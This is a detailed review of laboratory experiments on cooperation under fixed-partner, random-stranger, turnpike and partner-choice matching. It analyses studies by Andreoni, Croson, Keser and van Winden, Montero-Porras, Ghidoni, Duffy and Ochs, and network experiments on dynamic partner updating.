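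These strangers' contributions were not more variable than partners' either. Within a group or pool, contributions had a standard deviation of about 3 tokens under both rules. Average contributions varied far more between partner groups, ranging from 1.00 to 9.45 tokens across the ten groups, but only from 0.98 to 2.61 across the six pools of strangers. Part of this difference arises because an average over 20 people fluctuates less than an average over four. But partner groups spread about four times as widely as pools, compared with the 2.2 times or so expected if everyone's contributions were independent.

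Andreoni and Croson report that strangers varied more than partners in Croson's experiment, but Keser and van Winden report the opposite. They may be referring to different measures, since a person can be unpredictable from round to round without the groups differing much, and vice versa.

### How a fixed group stays generous

Keser and van Winden explain their results by conditional cooperation, which means contributing if others do. When players changed their contribution, they moved it towards the others' average from the previous round about 80% of the time, whether they were partners or strangers.

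The same habit led to different outcomes because the mix of behaviour differed between the two conditions. One in five strangers never contributed anything, compared with one partner out of 40. People who never contribute lead others to contribute less, but don't respond when others contribute more. Strangers changed their contributions 619 times after contributing more than the others and 378 times after contributing less, while partners did so 230 and 193 times. Strangers' contributions declined steadily, while partners' stayed fairly high until the last few rounds and then dropped sharply.

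Groups that contributed more in the first round also tended to contribute more later, with a correlation above 0.9 under both matching rules. A fixed group that starts well can stay that way, whereas a generous player among strangers soon meets people from less generous groups. This explains why some partner groups did so well and others so badly.

The reputation model does little to explain why partners contributed more in the first round, because players saw only their group's total and could not tell who had contributed what. Keser and van Winden suggest that people who expect to stay together are more eager to signal that they will cooperate, and may also identify with their group. Their data do not separate these two motives.

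Players in these games can punish a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts everybody else in the group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. They suspected that people who hate being the "sucker" would pay to punish free riders. The option raised contributions among both partners and strangers. Among partners, a punisher may earn the money back if the offender contributes more in later rounds. Among strangers, punishment mostly benefits other people, so self-interest explains much less of the effect.

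### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, compared fixed and changing partners in a two-player game over a much longer period. In Brussels, 92 people played 100 rounds with a fixed partner, and another 96 played 100 rounds with a partner who changed every round. The payoffs were 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the players did not know exactly when the game would end.

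Fixed partners cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions, compared with 28.5% for randomly re-matched players. Gao and Raffo used these averages as a human benchmark for language models. Fixed partners also earned more, an average of 10.61 euros compared with 7.85, and their earnings varied more than twice as much.

The paper's *Supplementary Information* (2022) counts how often people cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round:

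| Previous round | Cooperated next, fixed | Cooperated next, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 95% | 80% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 57% | 59% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 33% | 15% |
| Both defected | 10% | 13% |

After a partner defected, players in the two conditions cooperated at nearly the same rate. Fixed partners were more likely to cooperate after their partner cooperated, but this difference directly explains little of the gap in overall cooperation. If shuffled players had responded to each outcome as fixed partners did, while facing the same outcomes as before, their cooperation rate would have risen only from 28% to about 31%.

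Most of the gap in cooperation comes from differences in the outcomes players experienced. Both players cooperated in 45% of rounds between fixed partners and 8% of rounds between shuffled partners. The fixed-partner figure would have been only 31% if the two players' choices had been unrelated, so fixed partners were matching each other's choices. The shuffled-partner figure was almost exactly what unrelated choices would produce. Small differences in how players respond can therefore build up into a large gap, because each round's outcome affects choices in the next.

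Judging by the counts, the gap also grew during the game. Six more fixed partners cooperated in round 100 than in round 1, while 26 fewer shuffled players did, which widened the gap by about 34 percentage points. Cooperation among fixed partners did not collapse at the end as it did in Keser and van Winden's experiment, probably because the players did not know which round would be the last.

#### What shuffled players knew

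It matters whether shuffled players learned anything about a new partner. Montero-Porras and colleagues write that participants could observe "the actions of their partner in the previous round", even when that partner had changed. This could mean the last move of either the new partner or the old one.

The second reading is more likely, because the paper explains elsewhere that the screen reminded players of their own and their opponent's actions in the last round, and the analysis treats these two actions as one joint outcome. If so, shuffled players knew nothing about the person they were about to face. If they instead saw one of that person's past actions, some indirect reciprocity would have been possible, and the experiment would have changed both the pairing and the information about partners. The counts above cannot settle the question, because both readings would produce the same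 totals for each outcome.

Whichever move shuffled players saw, it seems to have mattered less to them than to fixed partners. In a questionnaire after the game, 52% of shuffled players said that the other player's previous move had influenced their decisions, compared with 80% of fixed partners.

#### The strategy clusters

To find out what strategies people used, the researchers grouped players by how often they experienced each of the four outcomes. They then divided each group by how its members responded and fitted a statistical model to each subgroup's choices.

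Among the fixed partners, 30 people mostly experienced joint cooperation, 30 mostly experienced joint defection, and 32 had mixed experiences. Some players in the cooperative group retaliated against early defections, much like tit-for-tat, and soon settled into joint cooperation. The others were more forgiving and reached joint cooperation less directly. Their play resembled "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy of repeating a move that paid well and switching after one that paid badly.

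Shuffled players also fell into three groups. Two groups of 38 people each mostly experienced joint defection. In the more extreme of the two, players usually defected even after their opponent had cooperated. The remaining 20 people cooperated more, and some kept cooperating after being exploited. The three groups contained eleven subgroups, compared with eight among fixed partners, and the boundaries between groups were less clear.

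Montero-Porras and colleagues say that fixed partners sort themselves into cooperators and defectors, and that shuffling prevents this. But some of this sorting is a product of the method. Two fixed partners necessarily experience joint cooperation and joint defection equally often, so a procedure that groups people by experience will tend to put them in the same group. Participants also did not choose their partners. The evidence better supports the finding that fixed pairs drifted towards one extreme or the other, which agrees with the wide spread between Keser and van Winden's partner groups.

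Shuffled players' strategies were noisier and harder to classify, as Andreoni and Croson would expect, but fixed partners differed more in how well they did. This helps explain the earlier dispute about variability, because which group is more variable depends on what a study measures.

#### Learning over the first 25 rounds

Montero-Porras and colleagues also analysed the game in four blocks of 25 rounds. In the first block, many players were still trying things out. The more forgiving cooperators, for example, mixed cooperation, retaliation and exploitation before settling on joint cooperation from round 26. The researchers conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning.

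The figure of 25 rounds is approximate because it is the length of the blocks. The analysis would look much the same if learning had ended at round 12 or 20. (In other long experiments mentioned in the paper, behaviour seemed to settle after 10 to 20 rounds.) Learning took far longer for some players, including one two-person subgroup whose members explored for 25 rounds, defected on each other for the next 50, and cooperated in the last 25.

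Still, if the same pattern holds in public goods games, the ten-round experiments of Andreoni and Croson fell entirely within this early phase and measured how people initially behave under each pairing rule, before most of the effect could develop.

### Why the gap varies

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The second-to-last column shows how many times, on average, a given pair of strangers would meet over all the rounds.

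| Experiment | Game | Rounds | Pool of strangers | Average meetings | Who cooperated more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Public goods, groups of 5 | 10 | 20 | 2.1 | Strangers |
| Croson | Public goods, groups of 4 | 10 | 12 | 2.7 | Partners |
| Palfrey and Prisbrey | Public goods, groups of 4, changing token values | 4 × 10 | 12 | 10.9 | Strangers |
| Keser and van Winden | Public goods, groups of 4 | 25 | 20 | 3.9 | Partners, 45% to 19% |
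| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 10 to 18 | 5.9 to 11.1 | Partners, 56% to 28% |

The type of game should matter because players can retaliate more precisely in a pair. A player who stops cooperating in a pair hurts only the person who defected, and both know why, whereas the same response in a group of four or five hurts everyone. Yet the gap between partners and strangers in Keser and van Winden's public goods game is almost as large as in the Brussels prisoner's dilemma, so retaliation against a known individual cannot be the whole explanation.

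The number of rounds probably explains more. Both long experiments found that partners cooperated much more than strangers, whose cooperation fell during the game. When players know which round is last, partners stop cooperating shortly before it, and those few rounds are a much larger share of a ten-round game than of a 25-round one. The average gap over all rounds therefore tends to be wider in a longer game.

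According to Andreoni and Croson, people seem to learn the value of a reputation only after playing several finitely repeated games, so partners in a single ten-round game may not yet have discovered their advantage. Andreoni and Miller varied whether players could build a reputation and what they believed about the chance of facing an irrational or altruistic opponent. Their results supported the reputation model, and they also found signs of "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory, which would help explain why strangers cooperate at all.

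The gap in cooperation between partners and strangers need not keep widening as players gain experience, because they may also learn to defect earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reviewed more than half a century of experiments and found inconclusive evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience. Initial cooperation depended significantly on the payoffs and the length of the game, contrary to what backward induction predicts. Comparisons of partners and strangers that use different payoffs or game lengths can therefore produce different results even if their players are equally experienced.

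The size of the pool matters in principle because strangers drawn from a small pool meet often, which makes them partly partners. Pool size cannot explain why Croson's results differ from Palfrey and Prisbrey's, since both experiments drew groups of four from twelve people. Small pools also do not remove the difference between partners and strangers, since the largest gaps in the table come from experiments whose strangers met several times. In the Brussels experiment, each shuffled player faced every other person in the session about six to eleven times, without knowing it. None of the five experiments changed the pool and nothing else, so we cannot tell from them how much lower cooperation would have been if those players had met only once.

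## How often strangers meet again

Experimenters often use random strangers matching to let people practise a game without keeping the same partner. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Testing static game theory with dynamic experiments*, note that Andreoni and Croson called this a "repeated single-shot" design. The name is less accurate for a whole game than for a single round, because repeat meetings become likely as rounds accumulate. In a pool of 24, a player has a 1 in 23 chance of facing the same partner in the next round, but about a 90% chance of meeting at least one partner more than once within ten rounds.

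To see why, follow one player through the game. In round 2, 22 of the 23 possible partners are new. If the player meets one of them, 21 of the 23 are new in round 3, and so on down to 14 in round 10. The chance of meeting ten different people is therefore

(22/23) × (21/23) × … × (14/23) ≈ 0.10.

The table repeats the calculation for other pools, again over ten rounds.

| Players in the pool | Chance of meeting anyone twice | Chance of meeting the first partner again | Different partners, on average |
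|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 100% | 87% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 99.8% | 58% | 6.8 |
| 24 | 90% | 33% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 9% | 9.6 |

The pool would need about 880 players to bring the chance of any repeat below 5%. But the 90% figure exaggerates the incentive to cooperate, because a player deciding how to treat the first partner cares about meeting that particular person again, and the chance of that is 33% in a pool of 24.

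A player's choice can also affect that player later through other people, even if no two players meet twice. In a pool of 24, a single defection in round 1 may have influenced everyone by the end of round 5.

### The turnpike rotation

The turnpike rotation rules out both. Ghidoni and colleagues trace it to Robert Townsend's 1980 model of money, in which people travel in opposite directions along a road and trade with whoever they pass. In their six-player example, players 1, 2 and 3 stay put while 4, 5 and 6 move past them.

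| Round | Player 1 meets | Player 2 meets | Player 3 meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 defects against player 4 in round 1. Player 4 may respond by defecting against player 3 in round 2, and player 3 may then defect against player 5 in round 3. But player 1 has already met player 5 by then, and player 1's last partner, player 6, met player 3 before player 4 could defect against player 3. However long the rotation, a player's choice can affect only people whom that player has already met or will never meet. Kamecke's result that each round stays a separate one-shot game depends on this.

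The rotation limits the length of the game, because the number of rounds cannot exceed half the number of players. Ghidoni and colleagues needed all 20 seats in their laboratory for ten rounds, and the 100-round experiment in Brussels would have needed 200 people in one session. If a random draw determines when the game ends, the rotation could run out first, however large the session.

One supergame can influence later ones through shared partners. Camera and Casari remark that preventing this takes very large sessions, so they settled for a weaker rule, under which no two people were in the same group of four more than once. From the third supergame on, two members of a group might still have a past opponent in common.

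### Groups of four, groups of six and the turnpike

To test whether these differences affect behaviour, Ghidoni and colleagues had 218 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 150 points if both cooperated and 68 if both defected, while a player who defected alone earned 210. (A player who cooperated alone earned 38 points according to the participants' instructions, but 30 according to the paper's payoff table.) These payoffs give g = 0.73, so the temptation to defect was somewhat weaker than in the standard 3, 0, 5, 1 game.

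Seventy-two people played in matching groups of four and 66 in groups of six. They knew the size of their group and were randomly re-matched after every round. The other 80 played under turnpike matching, and their instructions explained that nothing they did could affect a later partner's decisions.

The cooperation rate was 30% in groups of four, 16% in groups of six and 18% under the turnpike. The table shows regression estimates of how many percentage points lower cooperation was than in groups of four. The estimates with controls adjust for each person's risk aversion and concern for other people's earnings, which the researchers measured before the game.

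| | Round 1 | Round 1, with controls | All rounds | All rounds, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of six | −19.3 (p = 0.012) | −17.0 (p = 0.027) | −11.1 (p = 0.012) | −9.8 (p = 0.032) |
| Turnpike | −20.4 (p = 0.006) | −19.4 (p = 0.008) | −8.7 (p = 0.057) | −8.6 (p = 0.062) |

The first-round gap is the most informative because nobody had yet had a partner to react to. People in groups of four must have started out more cooperative because they expected to meet the same few people again. In the last round, with no more rounds to come, the differences were no longer significant. Both results fit the idea that people cooperate partly for strategic reasons.

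Cooperation seems to be much higher in groups of four than in groups of six, but no higher in groups of six than in the turnpike. This suggests a threshold at a re-meeting probability between 0.20 and 0.33. If cooperation instead rose in proportion to that probability, the all-rounds estimates imply that groups of six should have cooperated about 5 points more than turnpike players. They cooperated 2 points less, with a margin of error of about 7 points implied by the p-value, so a proportional rise is only just outside the plausible range. The first-round estimates, with a margin of about 16 points, do not rule it out.

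The timing of the sessions is another reason for caution. All four sessions with groups of four took place on two days in June 2016. The groups of six played in October 2016 and November 2017, and only one of the four turnpike sessions took place in June 2016. If the students who signed up that June were more cooperative, some of the apparent effect of group size would be due to the date.

Ghidoni and colleagues also examined how players responded to their previous partner's choice. In their regression table, players in groups of four were 21 percentage points more likely to cooperate if that partner had cooperated, compared with 12 points in groups of six and 13 under the turnpike. (The paper's text gives 16 points for groups of four, but the order of the three pairing rules hardly changes.) They interpret the stronger response in groups of four as a sign of contagion. A simpler possible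 explanation is that players in groups of four have a one-in-three chance of keeping the same partner, so that partner's behaviour is a better guide to what comes next.

The turnpike result is odd under either interpretation, because the previous partner has no connection with the next one. Perhaps people took one partner's cooperation as evidence about how everyone else in the room would play. Earlier rounds still affect how people play, even when the pairing rule removes every strategic link between rounds.

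### The meta-analyses

Ghidoni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in published public goods experiments with random strangers. They collected 23 treatments from 14 studies, with 923 participants in all, including the strangers in Andreoni's, Croson's, and Keser and van Winden's experiments. Groups had two to five members, drawn from pools of 10 to 24 people.

The ratio (n − 1)/(m − 1), where n is the size of the playing group and m the size of the pool, ranged from 0.08 to 0.44 across treatments. An increase of 0.1 in this ratio was associated with a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the share of the endowment contributed over all rounds (p = 0.009), after controlling for the return on contributions. In the first round, the rise was 4.8 points (p = 0.085). Treatments with ratios above the median of 0.2 had contribution rates 14.3 points higher than the others, close to the gap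 in the prisoner's dilemma experiment.

(n − 1)/(m − 1) is the chance of meeting one given member again, although the paper calls it the chance of meeting at least one. The two chances are equal for pairs but differ widely for larger groups. In groups of five drawn from a pool of 20, a player's chance of meeting a given co-member again is 4/19, or 0.21. The chance of meeting none of the four current co-members again is (15 × 14 × 13 × 12)/(19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or 0.35, so the chance of meeting at least one is 0.65.

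| Design | One given member again | At least one member again |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pairs from 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Groups of 4 from 20 (Keser and van Winden) | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Groups of 5 from 20 (Andreoni) | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Groups of 4 from 12 (Croson) | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The regression is still valid despite the mislabelling, and it shows that contributions rise with the chance of meeting a given person again. But the mislabelling undermines the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. Andreoni's strangers were barely more likely to meet again than pairs from a pool of six by the measure in the first column, but about twice as likely as pairs from a pool of four by the measure in the second. Finding a threshold at 0.2 in one kind of game therefore does not confirm the same threshold in the other.

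Another reason for caution about this result is that the 14 studies differ in many ways besides the size of the pool. When Ghidoni and colleagues also controlled for the size of the playing group, the rise for each 0.1 fell from 7.6 points to 6.0 (p = 0.094). When they controlled for the size of the pool instead, the rise was 7.9 points but less certain (p = 0.055). They also found no public goods experiment that used a turnpike, so the analysis cannot show what happens when the chance of meeting again is zero.

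The effect also persisted in the last round, at 7.3 points for each 0.1 (p = 0.036), although by then nobody had any reason to think about future meetings. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that people in public goods games can "defect" by contributing slightly less than others, so earlier differences carry over to the end. Unmeasured differences between the studies would also produce this pattern.

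In the 2019 published version, Ghidoni and colleagues added a meta-analysis of earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments. They also found high cooperation there when players were likely to meet the same partner again. In the working paper, they had written that such an analysis was less appealing because prisoner's dilemma experiments rarely use strangers matching.

### Random against perfect strangers

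Botelho and colleagues compared random and perfect strangers in a two-person public goods game. At the University of Central Florida, 180 students played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. In the four perfect-strangers sessions, which had 24 or 26 people, nobody met the same person twice. In the nine random-strangers sessions, the pairs came from pools of 6 to 16 people.

The students also played ten rounds of a game with punishment, before or after this one, so the ban on repeat meetings had to last 20 rounds. A turnpike design, which also prevents indirect influence, needs 40 people for 20 rounds. The perfect strangers here could therefore still influence later partners through others. If this had any effect, it should have made them behave more like the random strangers.

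Random strangers began by contributing about 8 tokens (40% of their endowment) and perfect strangers about 5 (25%). Contributions in both groups then declined. Botelho and colleagues modeled the decision to contribute separately from the decision about how much to give. They concluded that perfect strangers were 30 percentage points more likely to contribute nothing (p = 0.055), while the amounts given by those who did contribute did not differ significantly. They also estimated that each extra member of a random pool lowered the chance of contributing by 2.4 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.119).

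The 30-point estimate is probably too high. The model sets the pool size for perfect strangers to zero, so the estimate compares them with random strangers from a pool with no members. For the smallest real pool, which had six members, the same estimates imply a gap of roughly 30 − 6 × 2.4, or 16 points. The gap would close at 12 or 13 members, whereas Botelho and colleagues calculated 17.

The two conditions also differed in the return on contributions. In every session with random strangers, each player received 0.8 of a token for each token contributed, but in two of the four sessions with perfect strangers, each received only 0.6. The model corrects for this, and the correction is large because the higher return made people 37 percentage points more likely to contribute. But that estimate comes entirely from comparing the two low-return sessions of perfect strangers with the other two.

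Fehr and Gächter reported in a footnote that perfect strangers behaved essentially like random strangers in their public goods experiment. Botelho and colleagues object that the perfect strangers met no one twice in the first six rounds but may have done so in the next six. In their journal article, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2009) conclude only that the chance of a repeat meeting is not always small enough for people to behave as if they were playing once.

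They also applied their model to data from the original experiments on partners and strangers. Croson's strangers were 42.5 percentage points less likely than partners to contribute anything. In Andreoni's data they found no significant difference overall, so that experiment's surprising result that strangers contribute more seems less in need of an explanation.

### When nobody knows the last round

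All these experiments had a fixed number of rounds. Camera and Casari let a random draw end the game instead, as did Duffy and Ochs, but the two studies' results with random strangers were very different from each other.

Players in Camera and Casari's groups of four cooperated in 59.5% of their decisions, even though they saw only the choices made in their own pair and could not recognise anyone. Cooperation rose with experience, from 55.2% in the first two supergames to 66.5% in the last two. After a partner defected, players became much less cooperative and stayed that way, as the contagion strategy requires, though about 40% of behaviour did not fit that strategy.

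Duffy and Ochs mostly used pools of 14 subjects. In the first round of the first supergame, random strangers cooperated in 42.9% of decisions and fixed partners in 48.2%, which is not a significant difference. The gap widened with experience, and over whole sessions the rates were 7.5% for random strangers and 54.9% for fixed partners. From the first half of a session to the second, cooperation fell from 10.5% to 4.5% among strangers and rose from 46.2% to 63.4% among partners.

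The pairing rule affected cooperation more than people's earlier habits did. In four further sessions, Duffy and Ochs changed the rule partway through without warning. Groups that had learned to cooperate with fixed partners stopped almost at once when they were switched to strangers, and uncooperative strangers began cooperating as soon as they had fixed partners. Telling strangers about a new partner's last payoff or action helped little, and cooperation still averaged below 20%.

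Duffy and Ochs concluded that random matching discourages people from treating a session as one long game. Botelho and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, but the two conclusions are compatible if strangers in a large enough pool behave much as they would in a one-shot game.

### Pool size or payoffs?

Camera and Casari used smaller pools than Duffy and Ochs, but their game also lasted longer and gave players less reason to defect. Defecting against a cooperator raised a player's earnings from 25 points to 30, compared with 20 to 30 in Duffy and Ochs's game. The table compares the pools, and its fifth column multiplies the expected number of further rounds, δ/(1 − δ), by the chance of meeting the current partner in any one of them.

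| Experiment | Pool | δ | g and ℓ | Expected further meetings with a current partner | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari, added sessions | 14 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 23.6% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.8 | Not significantly different from the pool of 14 |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.7 | 7.5% |

The best evidence that pool size matters comes from the added sessions in the second row, which kept Camera and Casari's payoffs and continuation probability but put 14 people in each pool. Cooperation was 23.6%. These players took part in only one supergame, so the fairest comparison is with the first two supergames played by groups of four, where cooperation was 55.2%, more than 30 percentage points higher.

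Duffy and Ochs, however, found that under random matching, pools of six did not cooperate significantly more than pools of 14. But they compared only three sessions with four. With so few sessions, their test could reach the 5% level only if every small pool had cooperated more than every large one, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Even so, the frequency of meetings alone does not easily explain cooperation in the pools of six. Their members could expect 1.8 further meetings with a current partner, slightly more than the 1.5 in Camera and Casari's pools of 14, yet they still seem to have cooperated less. Experience may explain some of the difference, because Duffy and Ochs averaged over many supergames in which cooperation was falling. The payoffs are the other obvious possible explanation. An experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis, which Camera and Casari cite, fits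 that explanation reasonably well. It used pools of 10 to 14, a continuation probability of about 0.89 and a temptation of g = 0.83, and cooperation was 19.2% and falling.

Payoffs and pool size may jointly affect cooperation through how much a group cooperates at the start. Duffy and Ochs asked some of their players how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a one-shot game. Between 21% and 50% of those asked, depending on the session, said they never would. Among the rest, the median answer was 8 of the 13, or 62%. Only 42.9% of randomly matched strangers cooperated at the outset, so a typical conditional cooperator soon had reason to stop cooperating.

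Camera and Casari's groups of four, by contrast, began their supergames with 73.5% cooperating, and their pools of 14 with 55.3%. If these people had similar requirements, the groups of four started above the level needed for most conditional cooperators to keep cooperating, and the pools of 14 started below it. The requirement probably varies with the payoffs, so the fit with these starting rates may be partly luck. But starting on opposite sides of that level would explain how a fairly modest difference in first-round cooperation could grow into the gap between 59.5% and 7.5%.

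Whether the pool of players changes during a session could add to this. Duffy and Ochs drew every supergame from the same people, so players who had given up on cooperation met the same people again. Some tried to restart cooperation in the first round of each new supergame, but fewer did so as the session went on. Camera and Casari's players joined a group of new people for each supergame.

Frequent meetings within a small group evidently do more for cooperation when players can recognise each other. When Camera and Casari showed everyone's past choices without names, cooperation in groups of four was 58.6%, about the same as with no such information. With names it was 81.5%, and players mostly punished only those who had defected against them personally.

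Cooperation among strangers can also change considerably when the pool size stays the same. In *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022) had people play a repeated donor game in pools of twelve and in fixed pairs. In the standard version, donors could give everything or nothing. When donors could also give part, cooperation in the pools of twelve rose by roughly half in some versions, if small gifts created enough benefit, but there was no such effect in fixed pairs.

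## Experiments in which players choose their partners

Frequent partner changes can raise cooperation when players decide whom to leave and whom to join, whereas cooperation tends to fall when the experimenter keeps breaking up pairs. A player who leaves a defector punishes only that person, while a player who retaliates in a public goods game by contributing less hurts the whole group. Leaving also helps cooperators find one another. But defectors can leave too, which lets them exploit one partner after another.

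### Sorting and starting afresh

Partner choice can group cooperators together even if nobody changes their behaviour. Imagine a large pool in which half the players always cooperate and half always defect. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. After each round, pairs follow the Out-for-Tat rule and stay together only if both players cooperated, while everyone else draws a new partner at random.

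| Round | Cooperators who have a cooperating partner | Average points, cooperators | Average points, defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 86% | 2.57 | 1.57 |

From round 3 on, cooperators earn more than defectors in each round, and by round 6 they have also earned more in total. Cooperators who find each other leave the pool, so defectors increasingly meet other defectors.

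In practice the pool may not empty like this, because new players arrive and pairs break up for other reasons. If a share c of the pool cooperates, a defector who changes partners every round averages 1 + 4c points a round, which is more than a settled cooperator's 3 points when c exceeds one half. If everybody cooperates with newcomers, players earn more by defecting and moving on, however long the game lasts.

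In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) model partnerships that either player can end after any round. New partners know nothing about each other's past. Cooperation can survive if new partners first go through a trust-building period in which both defect, because a player who betrays a partner then has to go through that period again with someone else.

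Suppose the period lasts h rounds. In the rescaled payoffs, a player who betrays a cooperating partner gains g and then gets 0 instead of 1 for h rounds. Cooperation therefore pays if

g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δʰ.

With g = 1, one round of initial defection is never enough, but two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62. The threshold falls towards the fixed-partner value of 0.5 as h grows. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, use the same logic in a model where a pair starts over whenever the two players' actions differ. They call the initial defection a "hazing period".

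With two rounds of hazing at δ = 0.9, each player loses 3.8 of the 30 points that immediate cooperation would bring. Both partners would gain by skipping it, but if every new pair did so, a defector could leave for a new partner without losing anything. A population that hazed new partners would also have a measured cooperation rate of zero in the first round, the round that Dal Bó and Fréchette mostly look at.

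In most experiments on partner choice, players see something of a potential partner's past, which makes it harder for defectors to start afresh.

### Choice or mere turnover?

In these experiments a player usually has several partners at once. Two linked players play each other in every round until one of them cuts the link. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested whether cooperation depends on who controls the links, with 785 people in 40 networks.

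*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with groups averaging 20 people. The software linked each possible pair with a probability of 0.2, so players had about four partners on average. A player who cooperated gave up 50 points per partner, and each partner gained 100. Players had to treat all their partners alike. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8.

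| Condition | What happened to the links | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Fell |
| Random | The experimenters reshuffled them every round | Fell |
| Viscous | Players could change 10% of pairs each round | Fell |
| Fluid | Players could change 30% of pairs each round | Stayed high |

In the viscous and fluid conditions, the software picked pairs of players at random and let one member of each pair cut the link between them, or create one if they weren't linked. Before deciding, that player saw what the other had done in the last round.

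The random condition separates the effect of choosing partners from the effect of changing them. Shuffling replaced most of a player's partners every round, far more than the fluid condition allowed, yet cooperation fell. If changing partners were enough to sustain cooperation, the shuffled networks should have had the most of it. Cooperation was higher in the fluid networks because people tended to break links with defectors and form them with cooperators.

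Cooperation may have declined in the fixed networks because this game's benefit was too low relative to its cost. According to *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, people can sustain cooperation in a fixed network if the ratio of benefit to cost is greater than the number of neighbours. Here the ratio was 2 and players had about four neighbours, so the rule correctly predicts a decline. That study also found that cooperation decayed when players were randomly shuffled.

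Some freedom to move does not increase cooperation if players cannot pick their partners precisely. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the cooperators at their edges stopped tolerating defecting neighbours.

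Partner choice may also change how people respond to their existing partners. Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the fixed, viscous and fluid conditions and concluded that defectors in fluid networks were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract new partners. The support for this is mixed, because over all rounds the estimated influence of cooperating neighbours on defectors was about the same in the fluid and viscous conditions (regression coefficients of 1.48 and 1.50).

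### Letting players pick anyone

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012), players had much more control over their partners. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners. Players saw everyone's choices from up to five previous rounds, under anonymous identifiers, and could propose a link to anyone. Either partner could cut a link, but both had to agree to a new one. A player whose proposal was rejected lost that chance to add a link, which discouraged defectors from repeatedly proposing to cooperators.

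The researchers varied how often players could change partners (after every round, every three rounds or every six) and how many changes they could make each time (one, three or five). This allowed each player between 1 and 55 changes over a whole game.

When players could change partners at least every three rounds, cooperation started higher than in fixed networks and stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end of the game. Even one change every three rounds had a significant effect. Faster updating raised cooperation further, though by less and less, and Wang and colleagues found no rate at which it became harmful. When players had only one opportunity to change partners, in the middle of the game, the effect was small.

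One change every three rounds is less frequent than in the viscous condition of Rand and colleagues' experiment, where players did not sustain cooperation. Each player in that condition belonged to about 19 pairs. Each round, 10% of these pairs came up and the player made the decision in half of them, or roughly one decision per round. Being able to choose which link to change evidently made each decision more valuable.

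The participants were also unusually experienced. Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, which had 24 players each. They played 21 games each on average, though some played only once. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and corrected for experience, but people who have played many times may still use partner choice better than beginners.

### A peak at 70%

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested a wider range of update rates. They recruited 1,529 people, each for a single game, and ran ten networks at each of nine rates: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of pairs per round. Networks averaged 17 people. Players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds.

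The rules were otherwise close to those of Rand and colleagues. The costs and benefits were the same, and one randomly chosen member of each pair decided about the link. About 65% of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best at a rate of 70%, where it stayed relatively steady. It clearly declined at 0, 30 and 100%.

Shirado and colleagues explain the peak by comparing how fast cooperators cut links to defectors with how fast defectors created new ones. Early in the game, people wanted as many partners as possible and often linked even to defectors, but they became choosier once they had enough. At low rates, cooperators had too few chances to cut the links to defectors they had accumulated. At 100%, they cut many such links at first, but defectors kept reconnecting. Cooperators cut links to defectors faster than new ones formed only at rates between 70% and 90%.

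Cooperators who could not leave defectors often began to defect themselves. A cooperator was more likely than not to switch once fewer than about 42% of neighbours cooperated, while a defector was more likely than not to start cooperating only if more than 86% did.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Wang and colleagues | Shirado and colleagues |
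|---|---|---|
| Who selects the pair | The player | A random draw |
| Who must agree to a new link | Both players | Only the player who decides |
| Pairs open to change each round | Up to 43% in the main experiment | 0 to 100% |
| Games per person | About 21 on average | 1 |
| Effect of faster updating | Rises and flattens out | Rises, then falls above 70% |

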